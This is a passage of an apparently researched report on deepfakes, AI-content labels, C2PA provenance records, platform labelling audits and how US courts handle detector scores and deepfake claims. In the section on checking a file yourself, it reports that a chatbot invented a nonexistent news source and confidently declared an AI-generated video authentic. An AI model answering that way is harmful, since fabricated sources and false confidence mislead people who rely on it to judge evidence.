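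Participants were also bad at noticing whether the labels were accurate. Of those who had seen only correct labels, 67% thought some AI images had gone unlabelled and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled. In the group where a third of the images were mislabelled, the figures were 72% and 53%. The questions were leading, which may have raised all four numbers, but the two groups still gave nearly the same answers. People said they would lose trust in labels if they became aware of mistakes, but losing trust can't protect them from mistakes they don't notice.

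Fewer experiments have directly tested advice from a detector than "AI-generated" labels on social media posts, and the two aren't quite the same. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people were 66% accurate at spotting deepfake videos by themselves and 73% accurate with help from a machine. The average gain of seven points is useful, but it doesn't show how often people abandoned a correct answer because of the machine. One would need that figure to estimate the influence of a wrong verdict.

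It isn't clear that an explanation would help, either. The nearest evidence concerns general advice. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), researchers gave some participants written tips on spotting fake faces. They got better at recognising fakes but worse at recognising real faces, apparently because they called more faces of both kinds fake. Similarly, in two studies cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, viewers who were warned about deepfake videos grew more sceptical of both real and fake videos.

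An explanation about one file, such as a highlighted patch where the lighting is wrong, might work better because it gives the viewer something to check, but it might also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found that people still made many errors on deepfakes after feedback on the specific items. It calls for controlled experiments that test whether detector outputs, displays of uncertainty or explanations improve judgment, and that measure both how often people are right and whether they rely on the tool when they should.

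A deepfake may still harm its target even when everyone believes a correct verdict that it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, some of whom watched a manipulated video of a politician. In the American version, the video made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The videos hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

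### Does it pay to call real evidence fake?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed some participants an invented response from the politician. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. A comparison group saw no response.

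Falsely denying a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the denial appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it attacked opponents. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, and political psychologists tend to call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.) In the first experiment, 44% of the people who saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The denials even raised support somewhat among supporters of the other party.

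It mostly failed for video. Two experiments each tested two tactics, and only one of the four tests found a significant gain. In that test, from November 2022, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The same tactic had no significant effect in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had heard more about deepfakes by the second experiment, or that the recent midterm elections had put them in a partisan mood. The share who had never heard of deepfakes did fall from 22% to 8% between the experiments, but the samples came from different survey companies.

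The text and video versions also differed in wording, so the result doesn't establish that people trust what they see. The politician only had to deny a story in the text version, but had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake in the video version. The second claim is bolder and may be harder to believe for that reason alone.

It's also unclear how the lie works. Support went up in most of the text experiments, but belief in the scandal didn't reliably go down. In the fifth experiment, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who saw no response, 44% agreed, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. The claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

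A later experiment did find a clear liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians giving a slurred speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology, both invented by the researchers. They rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

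This effect is much larger, at around one standard deviation, but the study isn't a replication of the earlier one. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so part of the gap may reflect the harm done by confessing. Only about a sixth of the effect came from the belief that the video was fake. The comparison with an apology can't fully explain the larger effect, though, because Schiff and colleagues also compared a misinformation claim with an apology in one text experiment, and the politician who lied gained only 0.10 standard deviations.

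The topic probably explains some of the remaining difference. Admitting to being drunk at work reflects more directly on someone's ability to lead than admitting to an insensitive remark does. The German participants, mostly students, had no stake in the politicians and few would have known the clips, whereas Grohmann and colleagues note that half the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers. The German study also ran in early 2024, when convincing fakes were more common. Testing whether video is losing its protection against false claims that it is fake would require repeating the American experiment with new clips and a group that sees no response.

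Falsely calling genuine content misinformation or a deepfake can make it less credible, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues' summary of *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023). The study examined such accusations against an authentic political speech and questioned participants in two waves, with 788 in the second.

The liar had no detector's verdict to cite in any of these experiments, so they don't show how much a verdict would strengthen a denial, particularly with video, where a denial alone has been least effective. In a further experiment by the American team, a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain from the denial.

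### From survey panels to courtrooms

Participants typically spent about 10 minutes on the image-label study and 15 minutes on the provenance study, and most of the other experiments also measured opinions right after a single exposure. Experiments this short would not show whether people who see thousands of labels over a year learn to ignore them or come to depend on them much more.

Survey participants also know they are being tested, which changes how they look at things. *Diverse Misinformation* found that people who hadn't been told to look for deepfakes were only 51% accurate at judging whether a video was real, 15 points lower than in the earlier experiment, where people knew what they were looking for. The provenance study probably overstates how much a record would affect ordinary users, because it walked participants through the provenance panel first, while someone scrolling through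 a feed gives each post a few seconds and may never open the panel. A bare label may lose less of its effect outside a study because it needs no click.

All these studies recruited members of the public, mostly from online panels in the US and Europe, and none tested judges, jurors or picture editors at work. Editors may be much harder to sway than survey participants because they can phone the photographer. Jurors can't make their own inquiries, have to reach a decision, and may hear an expert explain a detector's score for an hour. They might defer to that score far more than survey participants defer to a small label next to a post, or far less if the other side's expert is good.

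## What happens on platforms and in newsrooms

Researchers decide who sees a label in an experiment, but a real platform shows one only if it finds a sign that AI made the file and chooses to display the label. Journalists and academics have tested how often labels appear by posting pictures and videos they made with AI and recording what each platform did.

### Posting marked fakes

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated. In October 2025 they posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its note was in the description, which viewers had to click to open, and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning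 AI.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

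Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test from 21 September. The team, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, used ten popular generators to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account, with only the eight videos going to YouTube, and looked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

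| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Instagram's apparent rise from 14% to 82% calls for some caution because the two tests used different files, and Indicator found that even the device it uploaded from could change the result. Six of Instagram's 14 labels in September also seem to have appeared only in the post's description. Still, the results have improved with each round of testing, and platforms probably label more AI content than they did a year ago.

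### Where the record gets lost

A file can lose its provenance record before anyone uploads it. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept a video's Content Credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Indicator lost the metadata when it saved an AI video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere, and cropping also removed it. People do these things every day without meaning to deceive. Some files never had a record, because the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark when the Post tested it.

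If the record survives, the platform has to look for it in the right format. In March, Meta's generator wrote its disclosure in an ordinary metadata field defined by the IPTC, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in a C2PA manifest. The IPTC inferred from Indicator's results which formats each platform was reading. Instagram seemed to check the IPTC field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but recognised only OpenAI's manifests because Google's were more complex. A picture from Meta's generator could therefore get a label on Instagram and none on LinkedIn, although Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, both help to run C2PA.

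The IPTC recommends that generators write the disclosure in both formats. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". He is probably right about files that arrive with their records intact, since mismatched formats are an ordinary engineering problem.

Labelling was still inconsistent in September. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files that Rijsbosch and colleagues posted, although it says it reads C2PA records. YouTube missed the OpenAI video, although according to the IPTC it had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March. All four platforms labelled every file they received from Google's Gemini. Files from the generator Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Instagram still labelled the Luma image and YouTube the Luma video,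 so these two platforms may use something besides metadata.

A platform can also read a file's provenance data without showing it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Finally, the platform may remove the record while processing the upload. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect. TikTok consistently attached a new signed record of its own label, but the other platforms mostly didn't. Someone who downloads a labelled video from one of those other platforms and reposts it elsewhere will therefore often pass on a file with no manifest. A watermark can make up for the missing manifest, but only if the second platform can read it.

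### Deepfakes in ordinary feeds

These uploads were an easy test, because nearly all the files carried standard marks that nobody had tried to remove. In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 of other people's posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 terms related to politics and public safety, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then examined 500 of the posts by eye. Following European Commission guidelines, they counted a post as a deepfake if it looked like a genuine recording of something that exists or plausibly could.

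The 400 posts from the politics and safety searches included 43 deepfakes, and the platform had labeled only 14 of them (33%). With so few deepfakes, the true labeling rate for such searches could be from about 20% to 47%. The examples included invented war footage, many fake scenes with politicians, and short AI segments hidden inside longer compilations.

A viewer learns very little from a missing label. About 9% of posts from these searches, or roughly 36 in every 400, carried an AI label. Of the other 364, 29 were deepfakes. A post picked at random from the 400 had an 11% chance of being a deepfake, and an unlabelled post still had an 8% chance. It is therefore a serious mistake to treat a missing label as a sign that the platform has checked the post, as some participants in the image-label experiment may have done.

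Labels were much more common on the deepfakes found with the AI search terms. Someone who tags a video "madewithai" is making little effort to deceive viewers and may well add a label voluntarily. Creators applied around 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added them. This pattern means that labels are most often missing from the posts where viewers most need them.

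The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, among those with a view count. Two to four weeks after the researchers collected the posts, only four of the 75 deepfakes from all the searches had disappeared. Other users sometimes add the missing warning. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of posts on X with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. About 11% of the notes mentioned AI, but only 1% of the posts did.

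### When a real picture gets the label

All of these upload tests used AI-generated files, so they could reveal fakes that a platform missed but not genuine pictures that it wrongly labelled, which is the mistake that matters more to a photographer.

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 500 posts by hand and could not identify 323 of them as generated or manipulated. Five of the 323 carried an AI label, which the researchers take as a sign that they missed some sophisticated fakes. They may be right, but some of the five could equally be real pictures with a wrong label. If all five were real, the false positive rate would be about 1.5%, which is low for a newsroom but would affect a huge number of people on a platform with billions of posts. The researchers also can't tell from this sample how many genuine posts a platform removed before they looked.

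A photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled as AI-generated has few ways to object. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal against such labels. YouTube has since introduced an internal detection system (May 2026) and lets creators remove the labels it applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Creators can therefore correct mistakes quickly, but they can also remove accurate labels.

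Platforms can remove synthetic media or show it to fewer people, as well as label it. Under EU law they have to explain each moderation decision to the user and send a copy of the explanation to a public database. Instagram marked 9.31% of its entries from January 2025 to September 2026 as concerning synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those cases it had removed the content or shown it to fewer people. This suggests that a finding of "synthetic" sometimes has far more serious consequences for a user than a label. The figures can't be compared with the number of labels, because the database has no way to filter for labelling decisions. They also don't show how many of the decisions were correct, or how many depended on a detector.

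### Checking a file yourself

A person who sees a suspicious video with no label may ask a chatbot whether it is real. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on videos made with OpenAI's Sora. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, failed to spot 92% of them. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok attributed one AI video to a nonexistent news programme called "Sora News" and concluded that the video was authentic. A user given that confident answer and named source would have had to look up the programme to discover the error.

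OpenAI now offers a more limited but more dependable check. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), posted on 19 May, introduced a public page where anyone can upload an image to find out whether it came from ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or OpenAI's developer interface. The tool looks for a C2PA manifest from OpenAI and for Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI began adding to its images at the same time. OpenAI extended the tool to audio on 31 July, and its description of the tool now also lists PDFs, but not video.

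The tool covers only OpenAI's output, and its result is inconclusive when it finds no signal. According to OpenAI, one of its own files might show no signal because the metadata was lost, the watermark was damaged, the file is older than the marking system, it came from a product the tool doesn't support, or, for audio, the clip is too short.

A journalist can learn little from finding no signal. In a hypothetical example, a news desk has 200 suspicious pictures, of which 100 are fake. Twenty of the fakes came from OpenAI, and the tool detects 80% of those, or 16 pictures. The other 184 pictures include 84 fakes, so the chance that any one of them is fake has fallen only from 50% to 46%. Even if the tool detected every OpenAI picture, the chance would stay above 44%.

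Finding a signal is much more informative, but it can still mislead. OpenAI says a signal means that its tools generated or exported the file, but doesn't show whether the content is accurate or in the right context. A genuine photo sharpened in ChatGPT may therefore carry OpenAI's marks, which would allow the same trick as erasing the paper cup from the picture of the collapsed bridge.

Since July, other companies have been able to build the check into their own products. OpenAI's page carefully qualifies what a missing signal means, but a busy moderation screen that displays "no AI detected" would omit that qualification.

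Such detectors are still uncommon. In August 2026, Indicator looked at thirteen companies, found detectors for six of them, and fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Signing real footage in Ukraine

Many broadcasters have begun to work harder to prove that their own footage is real. Kodera (小寺, 2026) describes this change in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article for the Japanese technology site ITmedia that followed a conference on media provenance in Tokyo on 13 October. People once hoped that C2PA would help expose fakes. He argues that how to sign genuine material is now the more pressing problem, because generated video often has no visible flaws.

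In July 2026, with the country at war, Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, began testing Content Credentials on its website. Readers can click a small "cr" mark on a photo to see who published it and what changes they made. Suspilne says it will later extend the system to audio and video. According to Advanced Television's *Ukraine* (2026), the BBC's research department worked on the project, and the BBC's international charity paid for two professional cameras that sign photos as they take them. SSL.com donated the certificates, including one that identifies Suspilne as the publisher, which C2PA's core standard would not do.

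Two cameras can't meet the needs of Suspilne, a national broadcaster that also runs a network of local channels. Suspilne could sign a photo from a witness's phone before publishing it, but the signature would show only that Suspilne had published it, and readers would have to trust its editors about the rest. The broadcaster is fairly open about this. One of its developers, Kyrylo Taran, says readers shouldn't need to understand cryptography because "transparent algorithms under editorial supervision" will do the work for them.

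This arrangement is reasonable if readers already trust the broadcaster. The signature then protects readers who check it against altered Suspilne photos and photos falsely attributed to Suspilne. It does much less for people who think the broadcaster lies, or who see its pictures only on social media, where the platform has probably removed the record. Suspilne has published no figures on how many readers open the mark, and it is still working out how to make the information clear.

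Kodera's account shows that most newsrooms are far from having a complete system. Sony did not release the first camcorder that signs video until 2025. Adobe's Premiere editing program can preserve the provenance record, but the specialised programs that news editors use generally can't. A station's video servers, encoders and archive software also have to support the standard, or the signature won't reach the viewer. Adoption is further along for photographs than for video, and more of the photographs that reach broadcasters already have credentials.

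Kodera sets out a list of tasks for broadcasters:

- sign footage when the camera records it
- use the organisation's identity in the signature
- check which records the content management system keeps
- require C2PA support when buying equipment
- measure how many credentials survive the whole process

The last of these is the most useful, because without it a broadcaster could sign everything its cameras record and not know that an old server was deleting the signatures.

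### How an editor decides

Most of the footage that matters in a war comes from witnesses and governments and has no signature that a newsroom can check, so editors have to combine several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough by itself.

In his study of the Iranian video from Minab, Hany Farid checked the shadows, sound and scale for physical errors that a forger might make. Matching the scene to a street in Minab was a separate check, and it showed that the place existed. But a generator can start from a photograph of a real street, so even a perfect match would not prove that a missile had flown over it.

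A newspaper can report the story without settling whether the video is authentic. It can say who released the video, what the paper's experts checked, and what they could not confirm. It can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the file, such as witnesses, satellite pictures taken before and after, or a second video shot from another spot. Two clips from people who don't know each other are much stronger evidence than two detector scores for the same clip, because a forger would have to make both recordings agree, while two detectors may make the same mistake.

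A detector is most useful early in this process, when the editor has many clips and needs to decide which to examine. But an editor who sees a score of 0.9 before examining a clip may then take every odd shadow as confirmation that it is fake. Reporters who have already spoken to the person who filmed the clip and obtained the original file can more easily recognise a false alarm.

Even careful people disagree when they judge footage by eye. The three researchers who checked the 500 social media posts had substantial experience with AI-generated content and worked from a detailed set of rules. For most posts, two of them made each judgement separately, and they agreed 79% to 98% of the time, depending on the question. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 to 0.69. To resolve some disagreements, they had to search the web and look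 into the accounts that had posted the material, which a newsroom would have to do on a deadline.

The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Farid's analysis is far more informative than a label, but nobody could repeat it for each of the thousands of clips that appear on the first day of a war. By the time a newsroom has reached a careful verdict, a popular deepfake may already have been viewed 160,000 times. Platforms therefore have a large influence over first impressions, even where journalists later correct them.

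### The cases nobody reports

Indicator and the Post were looking for failures, which are more newsworthy than correct labels, while companies have an incentive to report successes. In July 2026 C2PA announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures. C2PA didn't report how many labels were wrong or how many AI videos had none. An audit of 59 uploads and a total of 3 billion labels can both be accurate, but neither gives the error rate for a typical day's posts.

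Newsrooms are even harder to study. When an editor rejects a fake before publication, there is usually no article about it, so successes are badly undercounted. Genuine videos that editors drop because a detector flagged them are undercounted too. Readers never see a decision they could challenge, and the person who filmed the video may never learn why it wasn't used.

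## What court cases and rule-making show

A judge who excludes a video from a trial usually has to explain why in front of both sides, sometimes in a written ruling. Editors who drop a video seldom have to explain their decision, so court records are one of the few places where outsiders can see whether a detector's score or a signed manifest changed a decision.

### How a recording reaches a jury

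Suppose an American tenant sues her landlord and offers a phone video of him threatening her, which he says is a deepfake. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, she must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the video is what she says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the video genuine. If so, the jury decides whether it is. The tenant can usually meet this standard by testifying that she filmed the video.

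A detector's score makes little difference at this stage. Even if the landlord has a report with a score of "86% fake" for the video, a reasonable jury could still believe the tenant, so the judge admits the video. A valid manifest would support her account, but she hardly needs one to meet such a low standard.

The landlord faces a harder test if he wants an expert to tell the jury about the score. Under Rule 702, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges also use factors from the Supreme Court's Daubert decision, such as whether the method has been tested and has a known error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. The technical evidence against the video may therefore need its own hearing, even though one witness's testimony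 can be enough to admit the video.

Many detectors could fail that hearing. Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026), in *86% fake*, argue that a proprietary tool with a confidence score and no audit trail is open to challenge under Rule 702. An expert who can't say how the tool reached its score can't rule out an innocent explanation, such as compression. The vendor may also update the model, so a second expert repeating the test a year later may get a different score. They prefer manual examination of a file's metadata and raw data, which is more stable. One of the three works for a digital forensics team, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about repeatability is sound.

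### Can a signed file vouch for itself?

Some evidence is "self-authenticating", which means no witness has to come to court to vouch for it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Hashes are well suited to Rule 902(14) because an examiner who copies the tenant's phone can compute the hash of the original video and of the copy, then certify that the two match.

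Both rules require a written certification from a qualified person, so a validator's approval of a C2PA manifest would not be enough, even though the manifest also contains a hash. Someone who understands the camera's signing process would have to certify that it produces an accurate result, and the tenant would have to give the landlord notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

Even with the certification, the tenant might have to defend the video. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and doesn't assure reliability. The landlord's expert could bring up the altered and expired credentials that security researchers have documented. But a signed file could save the tenant the cost of bringing a witness to court, which matters in a small case.

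Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, writes that the "vast majority" of photos submitted as evidence carry no provenance data. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) excerpted his article in the agenda book for its May meeting.

### What judges have relied on

*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, is one of the first known cases in which a court found that a party had offered a deepfake as real evidence. The plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with another exhibit showing the real witness. The speaker in the suspect videos spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and didn't pause where a person would, and the mouth movements didn't match the speech. According to an NBC News report in the agenda book, one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6, although the plaintiffs' account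 required features found only on an iPhone 15 or newer.

The judge dismissed the whole case as a sanction. She was also suspicious of the plaintiffs' other evidence, but wrote that the court did not have the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules as the committee's reporter, comments that the fake "appears to be one of the worst deepfakes ever". The case shows that a careful judge can spot a bad fake without a detector but may have no means of checking a better one.

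More often, a party claims that the other side's recording is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes five such cases:

| Case | Recording | What the court relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burnley v. Valentin* (federal court, Virginia, 2026) | Phone call about a settlement | A witness who knew the speaker's voice | Court accepted the recording as authentic |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa, 2026) | Video of alleged sexual abuse | Circumstantial evidence, and no sign of fakery | Appeal court upheld its use |
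| *United States v. Martinez* (federal court, California, 2026) | Wiretaps | The government's ability to authenticate the recordings | Defendant could not inspect the wiretap equipment |
| A claim against Caesars | Surveillance footage | An expert's report and the judge's own viewing | Court rejected the claim of tampering |
| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (federal court, 2026) | Police body-camera video | Time limits and the wrong legal procedure | Claim failed without a decision on the video |

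The *Burnley* court held an evidentiary hearing on the dispute, but then relied on a witness who recognised the voice. This is ordinary practice, but Capra argues that it is too weak for deepfakes because a good voice clone fools people who know the voice. He is right, although this doesn't show that the court got the answer wrong.

In the Caesars case, the company had a forensic analyst and the plaintiff had only a personal belief that someone had altered the footage. Caesars may well have been telling the truth, but a plaintiff with a sound suspicion and no money for an analyst would have looked much the same to the court.

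New York's highest court, by contrast, excluded a video in *M.S.* because it might be a deepfake and nobody had sufficiently authenticated it. A dissenting judge objected that the court was shifting the burden of proof by requiring anyone who offers a video to show that it isn't a deepfake. If other courts follow the majority, a person with genuine footage and no technical help could have it excluded merely because someone claims it is fake.

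No detector's score decided any of these cases. It isn't clear that any US court has yet ruled on whether to admit one as evidence, though courts don't publish every trial ruling. These cases therefore don't show that judges already defer to detectors or that they reject them.

Courts have a little more experience with software that changes a recording. At the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three men during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, a prosecutor wanted to zoom in on video using an iPad. The defence objected that Apple's software might add detail that the camera had not recorded. Although the defence had not shown that zooming altered anything, the judge told the prosecution to prove that it wouldn't.

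In the Washington case *State v. Puloka*, the court excluded a video that a party had enhanced with AI. It found that the enhanced version showed what the software calculated "should be shown" instead of what had happened, and that it would unfairly capture the jury's attention. The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that the two cases show courts improvising without a uniform standard. *Puloka* is the closest to a precedent for detectors, since the judge had to decide whether an AI tool was suitable for its purpose. But a court could treat detectors differently, because they assess an existing picture instead of producing a new one.

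### The deepfake defence

A defendant who calls a real recording fake is trying to benefit from the "liar's dividend", the doubt that deepfakes cast on real evidence, in front of a jury. Amyda argued throughout his trial, without evidence, that the video of him might be AI-generated. The appeal court called this "bare conjecture" but treated it as a matter for the jury. In *Martinez*, the judge likewise left the defendant free to tell the jury that the wiretaps were fabricated.

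Judges can limit this tactic. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence when its risk of confusing or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the texts in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge threw out a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer had told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

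Both courts objected to the lack of a foundation, and a detector's report could appear to supply one. Defendants who now have only a theory could upload the video to several detectors and bring to court the score most suggestive of a fake. If five detectors each wrongly flag 8% of genuine videos, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine video is 34%. At a false positive rate of 18%, the chance is 63%. Detectors tend to share weaknesses, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a judge should still ask how many tools the defendant tried.

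### A two-step burden

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for disputes in which a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. It is keeping the draft in reserve.

1. The challenger must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of fabrication. An accusation alone is not enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

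The second step is the main change, because the judge would decide whether the evidence is authentic instead of asking only whether a reasonable jury could find it authentic. A witness who recognises the people in the video would not normally be enough. The rule would also cover self-authenticating evidence, so a signed file could still be challenged despite its certification.

Now suppose the landlord brings the report that says "86% fake". The chance that the video is fake depends on how common fakes are among similar videos, as well as on the score. If the vendor calibrated its scores on a collection in which half the files were fake, and only 2% of videos like the tenant's are fake, an 86% score means about an 11% chance that the video is fake. A judge who overlooks this may conclude that fabrication is more likely than not, which would satisfy the first step.

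A judge who asked about this could reasonably find that the detector's score alone fails the first step. The landlord would have a stronger case if he added a sworn statement that the meeting never took place, or showed that the video has no matching entry on the tenant's phone. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested that a sworn denial from the person shown might be enough. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the denial sufficient. If Furman is right, the first step is so easy to meet that a detector's score adds little.

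Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, raised the opposite problem, asking how a challenger could ever make the required showing if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the circumstances can reveal a fake, such as the device it came from or the genuine files around it. But the landlord may have no access to the tenant's phone at that stage. A detector's report could then be the only evidence he can obtain, which would give the detector's vendor considerable influence over who gets a hearing.

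The draft leaves it unclear whether the landlord's report must itself satisfy Rule 702. When judges decide whether evidence is admissible, they are mostly free to consider material that a jury could not. A detector's score might therefore influence the judge's ruling even if no jury would ever hear the score.

If the landlord clears the first step, the tenant has to prove to the judge that the video is authentic. She could testify about when and why she filmed it, call someone who was present, and hand over the phone. Daniel considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously disputed. An examiner can check whether the video is stored among thousands of other files with consistent timestamps, and whether the phone's logs record its creation. Daniel does this work for a living, and he admits that a photograph of a screen can defeat the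 method. A valid manifest would be useful support. A genuine rating from a second detector would help much less, since it would mainly show that detectors give conflicting results.

The burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. A tenant who has lost the phone may be unable to prove that her genuine video is authentic, and under the second step the judge would have to exclude it. If she persuades the judge, the landlord can still argue to the jury that the video is fake. Furman compared this to a disputed confession, where the judge first decides whether to admit it and the defence can then tell the jury that the police coerced it.

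### Rule 707 and scores without an expert

The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. At present, a party might try to avoid Rule 702 by having someone who merely "pressed the button" read out the machine's answer. The version the committee published in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to any "machine-generated" output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

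A detector's score fits this description. If the landlord's nephew ran the video through a detection website and tried to testify to the result, Rule 707 would require the landlord to show that the detector was reliable. The rule would not determine whether the video was a deepfake, and it could not apply to a deepfake whose maker denied using AI.

By the deadline the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics said "machine-generated" was much too broad, and nobody seemed to like an exemption for "simple scientific instruments". *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a notice from the Washington Legal Foundation, objected that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters read the rule as a way to offer AI output without an expert, which the committee says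 it never intended.

Accounts differ on who then stopped the proposal. The law firm Proskauer writes that the Standing Committee, which reviews the work of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, sent it back for revision in June 2026. The Advisory Committee reports that it had already decided in May not to recommend action, so that technical experts could examine a new draft in the autumn. The Advisory Committee's report is a better authority on this than Proskauer's account.

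The new draft defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This would clearly cover a detector. A validator that compares two hashes probably wouldn't count, though the definition is loose enough for a lawyer to argue that it does. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances it would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

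A note to the draft lists questions for judges: whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, whether its training data are representative of the people involved, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. A vendor of deepfake detectors would struggle with several of these, since public tests often contain few genuine files and rarely report results by language or skin tone. The note also says that judges should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it, unless studies show a low error rate.

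### Secret software and paid experts

The tenant's lawyer would want to know the detector's threshold, how the vendor trained it, and how often it is wrong on compressed phone videos. The vendor may reply that this information is a trade secret. The federal discovery rules don't address this conflict specifically, and the committee considers it a matter for the civil and criminal procedure committees.

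Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, argue that a party who wants to use AI evidence cannot also object to all discovery about it, a view the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes. They recommend that courts order disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

This would help the tenant, but the vendor may be an outside company with no stake in the lawsuit, and it might let the landlord lose his evidence rather than reveal its methods. A protective order can also keep a serious flaw hidden from the next person accused on the basis of the detector's score. The tenant may not learn much from the code in any case, because a neural network's code doesn't show why it gave a particular score. Being allowed to test the detector on a few hundred videos known to be real or fake would probably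 help her more.

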